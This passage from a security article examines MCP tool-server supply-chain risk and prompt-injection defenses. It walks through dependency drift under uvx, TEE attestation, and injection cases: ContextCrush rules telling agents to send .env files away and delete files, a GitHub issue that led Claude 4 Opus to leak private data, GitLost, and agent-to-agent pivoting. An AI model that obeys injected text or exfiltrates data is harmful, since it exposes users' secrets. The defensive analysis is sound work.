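2. It read the release's list of declared dependencies. Such a list often gives a range, such as "version 1.12.3 or later", and each dependency has a list of its own.
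3. It looked on PyPI for packages that fitted all the ranges, which normally means the newest ones that do.
4. It installed them together, kept the result in a cache and started the server.

The project also had a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package the server depends on. uvx did not use it, so each rebuild could bring in new versions of about 60 packages. The version number in the configuration applied only to the server's own package and stayed the same across all 15 environments.

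Most starts didn't cause a rebuild. One server started 162 times in a week, usually from a cached environment. Even so, the cache contained 19 separate builds of that one release, made about two days apart. If a malicious version of a dependency stays online for three hours, as the Axios releases did, a machine that rebuilds every 48 hours has roughly a 6 per cent chance of installing it (3 ÷ 48). In a company with 100 such machines, about six would install it. A launcher that fetched packages at every start would be much more exposed, since 162 starts a week is nearly one an hour.

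Members of the Lean community (2025), who use a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, ran into the same mechanism by accident. Their tool server accepted any version of the MCP toolkit from 1.12.3 upwards, and uvx kept updating the toolkit until the server stopped working. The developer fixed this by requiring exactly 1.12.3, but the packages that the toolkit depends on can still change.

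Common advice on pinning overlooks this. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* describes a pinned version as a contract under which the client runs exactly one build until someone changes the configuration. Corelight's lab had followed that advice, but many users haven't. *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of AI coding agent configurations, found that 24.5 per cent of the 1,063 setups with MCP settings named at least one package without specifying its version.

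Corelight also reviewed a non-random sample of 35 tool servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup fetches dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or image build. The risk varies, because a user who runs a finished image keeps the same packages until somebody builds a new one. Lagermann says every administrator he has talked to was using at least one affected server, but he doesn't say how many administrators that was.

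### Freezing the packages

To stop the changes, Corelight froze five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks, and had the assistants launch the installed program directly. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages always matched the list from installation day. This is expected of programs that no longer download anything, but the test confirms that no other update mechanism was active.

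When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, including some that mattered for security. The MCP toolkit for Python shows how quickly this becomes a problem. GitLab lists a high-severity flaw in every version before 1.23.0, and a server with an older lock file would keep that flaw. Locking version 1.23.2, from 8 December 2025, would have avoided it, but Sonatype's *mcp 1.23.2* now lists three other high-severity flaws in that version, at least one of which affects every version before 1.28.1.

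An unlocked server gets security fixes and malicious releases equally fast. Lagermann set no fixed interval for renewing a lock file and recommended following the maintainers' advice. His own team checks the servers it maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning, with a change log, so packages change only when there is a reason.

A company with many agents first has to find out which servers it runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 85.2 per cent of applications keep their list of servers in a file, but the most common file name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7 per cent of those cases, so a scanner can't rely on one name the way it can with `package.json` in JavaScript projects. The study also found no vulnerability database for MCP servers, though general databases such as OSV list some of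 the packages.

### Definition, package, dependencies and configuration

People who say that they have pinned a tool server may mean any of four things.

| What the client pins | Change it can catch | Change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | A hidden instruction added to the description | New code behind the same description, as in `postmark-mcp` |
| Server package | A new release of the server | New versions of the packages underneath, as at Corelight |
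| Dependencies, through a lock file with hashes | A different version or altered copy of a listed package | Code that the server downloads while it is running |
| Configuration | A different command or address, or an added server | New packages that the same command fetches |

ETDI pins a tool's definition, so it would not have flagged the updates in Corelight's lab unless one of them had also changed a tool's description or schema.

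For the server package, a Git commit is a stronger pin than a tag. Docker ties the local servers in its catalogue to commits because somebody can delete a tag and recreate it on different code, whereas a commit's hash depends on the content. Corelight's result suggests that even pinning a commit may not fix all the code that runs. A commit covers every file in the repository, including any lock file, but the launcher still has to use the lock file to keep the dependencies fixed.

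A signature could cover the dependencies too. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) defines a release as the manifest, code and dependencies together, and the publisher signs one hash of all three. Under that definition, Corelight's 15 sets would have been 15 different releases, and a client would have refused the 14 that the publisher hadn't signed. But if the publisher adopts a compromised version of a dependency, the signature covers that version too, and the check passes.

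Even a complete lock file covers only what the installer installs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a server that loads its main code from an outside website each time it runs. Whoever controls the website can change the tool while the package and all its dependencies still match their hashes.

The configuration is easy to forget because it isn't part of the server. It specifies which command the client runs or which address it contacts, and it may contain permissions. Comparing it with an approved copy would have exposed the February 2026 worm that added a rogue tool server to the settings of coding assistants. In Corelight's lab, the same comparison would have found nothing because the configuration never changed. An approved configuration can also grant too many permissions from the start. In *Scanning the Harness*, 67 setups let the agent run any shell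 command or gave it similarly broad permissions, such as running any Python program.

### Remote servers and code the user never holds

With a remote server, the user can pin the tool definition and the address, but not the package or its dependencies. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the version records of all 21,643 servers listed in the official registry in August 2026. None of the 72,606 records contained a tool definition, so the registry can't show whether a provider has changed one.

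The registry does record each server's general description, packages and remote addresses. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6 per cent had changed silently, meaning that their description or destination changed but their identifiers did not. Much of this may be harmless rewording. It is more worrying that 370 servers moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name. Many were probably run by honest providers changing their hosting company, but a client that looked up the address again would not be told that the tool now ran elsewhere.

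Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding in Kraishan's code scan. This doesn't show that the changes were harmful, because the scanner looked for insecure code as well as hostile code, and only 56 per cent of the findings that Kraishan checked by hand were real.

In November 2026, OX Security published *Plug and Pray*, a study of 542,207 software components it examined between July and October. The components came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports several percentages for MCP servers, but they don't all describe the same group.

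| Finding | Share | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | Servers that OX Security flagged |
| Code that runs on installation or import | 16% | Servers that OX Security flagged |
| Malicious in the first version observed | 82% | Almost certainly malicious servers only |
| Source owner found | 70% | MCP servers, but unclear whether all or only flagged ones |
| Runs on infrastructure the publisher controls | 67% | MCP servers, but unclear whether all or only flagged ones |

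The 82 per cent can't refer to all servers, because Kraishan's scanner found a possible weakness of any kind in only 15.2 per cent of the servers it scanned, and most of those weaknesses were not signs of malice. It is less clear what the 67 per cent refers to. In the official registry, 35.9 per cent of version records gave a remote address, so OX Security's figure may describe flagged servers, or a collection with more remote servers. For comparison, the company found a source owner for 93 per cent of npm packages.

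The 82 per cent probably refers to malicious servers. If so, it is the most important of these figures for anyone who relies on pinning, because most of those servers had no earlier clean version and a pin made at installation would have preserved the malicious one. The share that began as attacks could be lower, since some servers may have been clean before OX Security first looked. For servers that were malicious from the start, checking the publisher or the code before first use would do more than any pin.

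### What hardware could prove about remote code

Some processors can give a client evidence of which code a remote machine is running. They have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The process of providing this evidence, called hardware attestation, has three steps.

1. When a program starts in the TEE, the processor calculates a measurement, which is a hash of the program's initial code and data.
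2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that belongs to the hardware.
3. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's keys and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

Suppose the calendar server's approved code hashes to 9. If the provider replaces it with code that also sells the guest lists, the measurement might become 20, and the client can refuse to send anything. An ordinary remote server could keep reporting 9 no matter what code it ran. The client also has to know that the signed measurement comes from the machine it is connected to. A demonstration project in Archestra's catalogue solves this by putting the measurement in the certificate the server presents when the connection opens. The project dates from March 2025, according to the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms.

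Somebody still has to establish that 9 comes from trustworthy code. That means reading the source, building it and getting exactly the same measurement, which requires a reproducible build. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 programs that run in TEEs. For 88 of them, the developers hadn't published both the source and a reference to compare it with. The researchers could reproduce ten of the other 27, but three of those required information that wasn't public. So about 91 per cent of the deployments could prove that they were running a particular program, but outsiders had no way to connect it to readable source code. A client could still pin such a measurement, but it couldn't distinguish a rug pull from an honest update.

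The measurement normally covers the code present at startup. If a server in a TEE started through uvx, the measurement might include the launcher but not the packages it then downloaded. Intel's TDX, one type of TEE, has registers that software can update while it runs. A developer could use them to add later code to the evidence, but would have to design the server to do so.

Physical access is another weakness. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key could sign false measurements. This is a serious risk if the provider is the suspect and owns the machine, but a provider that rents a machine from a large cloud company would find it much harder to attach the equipment.

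A few services offer tool servers in TEEs. Phala's *MCP Hosting in TEE* lists some that Phala hosts, including one for the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, and says that each application comes with an attestation report that users can check. It also claims that attacks such as command injection can't affect a server hosted this way, which isn't true in general. A server whose code is open to command injection has the same flaw inside a TEE, and its measurement will still be correct. Oasis' *Confidential MCP Servers for Agents* describes servers that the company Heurist is building on Oasis' technology, though attested servers on demand are still only planned.

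Siddique describes cMCP, a free gateway that checks each tool call against a policy inside a TEE and produces a signed record of the decision. An auditor can use the record to see which tools the agent called and which policy applied. The evidence currently covers only the gateway, not the tool server, which is the part that users of a remote tool would most want to verify. The project is labeled a developer preview.

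*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes that a server publish a signed statement of its identity and of how sensitive the data it handles may be. "Attested" here refers to that statement, not to hardware. The client checks the statement before connecting and then allows only the tools on its own list. Google's Gmail server publishes no such statement, so Metere's company, Enclawed, supplies the list itself. If hostile text leads the model to call a tool that deletes every message, the client blocks the call before anything reaches the network. Metere acknowledges that the scheme can't stop an approved server from misusing the tools on the list.

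### Who decides what a local server may run

A local server's code is on the user's machine, where the user can inspect and freeze it, but the client has to run a command there to start the server. Since April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic have disagreed over whether MCP should restrict that command.

OX Security's researchers were examining GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that lets users add a tool server by typing in a command and its arguments. They entered an ordinary operating-system command unrelated to MCP. The application returned an error because no tool server had started, but the command had already run, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. The researchers traced the behaviour to MCP's official toolkits. They say they then ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers, and that their reports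 led to ten vulnerability listings rated high or critical.

OX Security blames a design choice in MCP, not a mistake by one developer. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*. The Japanese journalist 三木 (2026) reports in *「MCPにシステム的な脆弱性」とセキュリティ企業が指摘 Anthropicは仕様として修正を拒否* that the company wants the official toolkits to run only what a manifest declares, or only commands on an approved list. Changing the toolkits would reach every application built on them. OX Security argues that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the problem.

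Anthropic called the behaviour expected and declined to change the protocol. It told OX Security that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change" to the configuration. In Anthropic's view, the application's developer is responsible for checking the command. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio servers.

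Anthropic's answer is convincing for a person who edits the settings on their own computer. They could run the same command without MCP, and a client can't tell whether a program is a tool server without starting it. The answer doesn't fit a web service in which strangers fill in the command, because the attacker then gives the permission and somebody else owns the machine. The service's developer made the immediate mistake by passing a stranger's text to the launcher, but a safer default in the toolkit could have contained it.

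An approved list of commands would offer limited protection. It would almost have to include uvx and its JavaScript counterpart, npx, because so many servers start through them, and both can download and run any package. 三木 also reports that OX Security got around existing restrictions in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. A manifest could protect better if it fixed the whole command, its arguments and the hashes of all the packages. This would also have stopped the changes that Corelight found.

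Until the toolkits change, OX Security advises developers to keep users' text out of the launch command and to run servers in a sandbox with limited access to databases and keys. The sandbox would help less on a workstation like Corelight's, where the tool servers need to reach the firewall and other management systems.

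## Hostile text from a genuine tool: the Context7 flaw

A tool server might return text that a stranger wrote, even if a user could inspect and freeze all of the server's code. Context7, a service run by Upstash, does this by design. It gives coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code up-to-date documentation for software libraries, and anyone can submit a library. In February 2026, the security firm Noma Labs told Upstash that an attacker could use Context7 to send instructions to other people's coding agents. Noma named the flaw ContextCrush.

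### From a library entry to a developer's files

Context7 let a library's maintainer add "Custom Rules", instructions that help an assistant interpret the documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the server delivered these rules to agents unchanged. An attack took three steps.

1. The attacker registered a new library on Context7, using a GitHub account.
2. He put hostile instructions in its Custom Rules.
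3. He waited until a developer's assistant asked Context7 about the library.

In Noma's test, the rules directed the assistant to look for `.env` files (which often contain passwords and keys), send their contents to a repository the attacker controlled, and then delete local files, supposedly as a clean-up. The assistant could do all this with the access it already had to the developer's machine, so the attacker never needed to connect to that machine.

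Noma reported the flaw on 18 February. Upstash started work on it the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitised the rules and added other safeguards. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack. The server had more than 8 million npm downloads, but that figure greatly overstates the number of people at risk, because a victim also had to ask about the attacker's library.

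Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but the security company VulnCheck gave it a medium score of 6.4 out of 10, listed in the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (NVD, 2026). VulnCheck scored the flaw as causing no harm to Context7 itself and serious harm to the systems connected to it. That fits the attack, in which the server delivered the rules as designed and the damage occurred on the developer's machine.

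VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* classifies the flaw as a failure to neutralise input used for prompting. Custom Rules are hard to neutralise because their purpose is to instruct the agent. A filter has to allow "use the newer function" and block "read this file first", and an attacker can keep rewording the second instruction until it passes.

### What the identity checks would have found

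Suppose the developer's client had applied the checks from the earlier sections to the poisoned documentation.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the answer come from Context7's server? | Yes |
| Did anyone alter it on the way? | No |
| Was the tool's definition the one the developer approved? | Yes |
| Was the client authorized to ask for documentation? | Yes |
| Did the library's registered owner write the rules? | Yes |

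All five results would have been correct, and the agent would still have received the attacker's instructions. Pinning the server's package wouldn't have helped either, because Context7 supplied the rules after installation, when the agent asked for documentation.

Some proposals, such as MCPS, would have servers sign every result. Context7's signature on the poisoned answer would have been valid, since Context7 did send exactly that text. A signature also identifies the author when the server writes its own text, as a weather service does if it writes its own forecasts. But Context7, mailboxes and issue trackers relay other people's text, so their signatures show only who passed it on. In either case, the signature doesn't show that an agent can safely obey the text.

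Signed results would still expose changes made by a gateway between the server and the client, and they would provide good evidence after an attack. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, Arora concludes that a signing project called Herkos would have added only a signed record of what happened in a similar attack through GitHub's tool server.

### Would it help to sign each contribution?

Maintainers could also sign their own rules, and Context7 could pass on their signatures with the documentation. A client could then detect rules that an intruder had attached to someone else's library. This wouldn't have prevented ContextCrush, because the attacker registered his own library and could have signed its rules with his own key.

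The signatures would be more useful if the client also had a list of authors it accepted. Upstash already lets teams restrict Context7 to named repositories or organisations, which would have excluded the attacker's library. Teams can also set a general filter, such as accepting only GitHub repositories with more than 1,000 stars. This takes less work but is weaker, since Noma warned that attackers can manipulate GitHub reputation and popularity rankings. A strict list can be inconvenient, because developers often need documentation for libraries they haven't used before.

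A verified label can also prove less than users expect. Shannon, a Context7 engineer, explains in the post *Quality and Safety in Context7* that a library can get a "verified" checkmark through a high trust score, through heavy use combined with a moderate score, or because its owner has claimed it. An attacker who registers his own library might be able to claim it. For a repository, the trust score depends on factors such as the account's age, followers, stars and activity, none of which describes the text the agent will read. Context7 scans submissions for prompt injection in two passes, but Shannon gives no figures for how many attacks get through.

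Even an author the developer trusts should have limited authority. The maintainer of a charting library is the right person to explain how to draw a chart, but has no reason to direct an agent to a password file. A signature identifies the maintainer but doesn't limit the maintainer's authority, so another control has to.

### The public issue that exposed private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) described a similar attack nine months before ContextCrush. The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, used GitHub's official tool server, Claude Desktop and a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. The researchers opened one containing instructions for an agent.

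The user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the public repository's open issues. The agent read the hostile issue and copied information from the private repositories into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read it. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and their salary.

The GitHub tool server was also genuine, and Invariant found no flaw in its code. To get data out, ContextCrush relied on the agent's access to the developer's files, whereas the GitHub attack used a single server to read the hostile text and then fetch and publish the private data. The user had given that server access to both public and private repositories, so a token that worked only at GitHub didn't prevent the theft.

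Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, called this a case of his "lethal trifecta" of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Invariant concluded that GitHub alone couldn't solve the problem by patching its server. GitHub has since added several protections to the server, but a later attack on another GitHub product supports Invariant's view.

That product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, lets developers describe an automated task in ordinary language and have an agent carry it out. In July 2026, Noma disclosed an attack on it called GitLost. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* explains that a public issue steered an agent that could both read other repositories, including private ones, and post a public comment. According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, GitHub's content filtering, firewall and threat detection were all running but did not stop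 the attack.

### Instructions passed between agents

Hostile text can also reach an agent through another agent. For example, a support agent might read a customer's message that contains an instruction to fetch an internal web page, then pass the instruction to a second agent as an ordinary task. The second agent could accept it because it trusts the first, even if it would have refused the same request from the customer.

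The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* reported in October 2026 that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had demonstrated attacks of this kind on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and others. He calls them "protocol pivoting" because the instruction enters through one communication system and exploits trust in another. Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that this is essentially a form of prompt injection.

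Vervier's objection seems right about the mechanism, since a model still obeys text that an outsider wrote. The new name is useful mainly as a warning that the text can gain authority as it is passed along. If the support agent, now a confused deputy, signed its request, the signature would correctly show who sent it, and the second agent would have even less reason to doubt it.

*Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, describes three scenarios. In one, a malicious agent impersonates another. In another, an agent trusts a delegated task too readily, and in the third, text from one protocol influences what an agent does through another. Signatures would help most with impersonation, and the Agent2Agent protocol has supported signed Agent Cards since version 0.3, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*. The other two scenarios can happen even when every agent is genuine.

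The repaired flaws are weaker evidence for attacks between agents than the Russian article suggests, because an attacker needs to steer only one agent to exploit them. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes them as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address he chooses, including those of internal systems. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, for example, didn't check the IP addresses it contacted. In JPMorgan's documentation server, one tool checked addresses against an approved list, but another fetched any address it received.

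Google fixed its server by adding lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against DNS rebinding, in which a harmless-looking domain name leads to an internal address. These checks work no matter who wrote the request or how many agents passed it along, so they are more dependable than asking a model to recognise an attack.

### Keeping private data and outsiders' text apart

Removing any one part of the lethal trifecta would have prevented the theft in Invariant's demonstration. Invariant proposed a rule limiting an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent had read an issue in the public repository, ordinary code outside the model would have blocked any call to a private one. Invariant sells the software that enforces the rule and reports no test of how often it blocks legitimate work. For instance, the rule would stop a developer from having an agent copy a function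 from one project to another in the same session. The rule also wouldn't have stopped ContextCrush, because the private data was in local files.

Stricter separation can cost a great deal. When Maloyan and Namiot blocked all transfers between tool servers, agents completed about a third fewer tasks.

Narrow permissions are more practical when the agent's task is predictable. An agent that only reviews public bug reports doesn't need a token for private repositories. It may not need most of the server's tools either, and GitHub (2025) now lets users choose individual ones. GitHub estimates that loading three to ten commonly used tools instead of the default set uses 60 to 90 per cent less of the model's context, so this restriction can also make the agent faster and cheaper to run.

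In Agentic Workflows, developers must declare every kind of change the agent may make, and the system blocks all others, according to GitHub's *Example*. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes further limits, including isolated containers and a firewall that allows only listed destinations. Similar limits on a developer's machine could have kept the agent in ContextCrush away from `.env` files outside its project. The firewall would have been less certain to help, because coding agents often need access to GitHub, where an attacker can create a repository.

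A permitted action can still leak data. The agent in GitLost could post a public comment, and a rule that allows comments doesn't by itself control what the agent writes in them.

### Filtering text by author

GitHub's lockdown mode, introduced in December 2025, checks each contributor. When an agent reads a public repository, the tool server gives it only issues, comments and pull requests by people with push access, meaning permission to change the code. This would have kept the stranger's issue in Invariant's attack from reaching the model. The mode relies on GitHub's account records, so contributors don't have to sign anything.

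Agentic Workflows has a more flexible version. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels of trust that depend on who wrote the text and whether a maintainer has endorsed it.

| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that are already part of the project's main branch |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories |
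| Unapproved | Text by other contributors, including first-time ones |
| None | Text by anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Anything from accounts that the maintainers have blocked |

The developer sets a minimum level. A gateway removes everything below it before the result reaches the model, and GitHub logs each removal. Maintainers can raise a stranger's comment to "approved" with a label or a thumbs-up, but somebody has to read the comment first.

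The main drawback of lockdown mode is that some agents have to read what strangers write. GitHub lists sorting new issues and detecting spam among the jobs for which developers may need to turn it off. Agents doing these jobs are the most likely to encounter hostile text, so they need especially tight limits on what private data they can read and what they can publish.

Filtering by author also fails if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, because the system will treat the attacker's comments as approved. The filter can also have ordinary bugs. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* records a bug in lockdown mode that made a server shared by several users look up everyone's permissions with the first user's credentials.

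Removing hidden text is a simpler measure. GitHub's server now strips invisible characters and other material that people wouldn't see on the page. This makes it harder to hide an attack from a maintainer, but it doesn't remove visible instructions like those in Invariant's issue. Trail of Bits offers a wrapper for tool servers that can hold back suspicious results until a person has reviewed them. It can catch visible instructions too, but the review interrupts the work.

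### Controlling where data may go

Filtering by author limits what the agent reads. A second kind of data-flow control limits where it may send what it has read. GitHub Next bases its design on decentralized information flow control, in which every source, destination and agent carries labels. Two rules apply to private data:

- An agent may read private data only if its own secrecy label includes that data's tag.
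- An agent may write only to a destination whose label includes every secrecy tag the agent has.

Suppose an agent may read a private repository called `payroll`, so its label is {payroll}. A public repository's label is the empty set, { }. When the agent tries to open a public pull request, a small program outside the model compares the two labels and blocks the call because the public one lacks `payroll`. The check doesn't depend on what the pull request says or whether the issue was hostile. But because it compares only the labels, it would also block a harmless public comment from the same agent.

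This rule would have stopped the leak in Invariant's attack, but GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows doesn't enforce it yet. The system tracks private data but doesn't block it from moving, so these labels don't prevent leaks between repositories.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its remote tool server scans the inputs of calls to public repositories for credentials and blocks any call in which it detects one, unless the user chooses to proceed. GitHub says the protection also covers actions such as creating an issue. The scan might have caught keys from a `.env` file if the agent had sent them to a public repository through this server. It would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move to South America, which don't look like credentials.

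### Asking the user

By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the GitHub attack. Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does, though DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents this as the researchers' suspicion. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the security company Elastic, also observe that users sometimes accept several calls automatically without checking their inputs or outputs. None of the three sources gives a figure for how common this is.

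Maloyan and Namiot assumed that users would be careful when asked for confirmation, yet nearly a third of cross-server attacks still got past them. An "always allow" setting removes even this partial protection, and the approval may cover far more than the user intended, as it did in OX Security's test of Claude Code.

Fewer prompts might work better. In the GitHub attack, the agent read several things but published only once. A client could allow the reads and ask for approval only before the pull request, showing the user that the destination was public and displaying the full text, including their salary. For ContextCrush, the client would need to ask before sending the `.env` contents and again before deleting anything. The second prompt should list the files, because "clean up temporary files" sounds like something a coding assistant might reasonably do.
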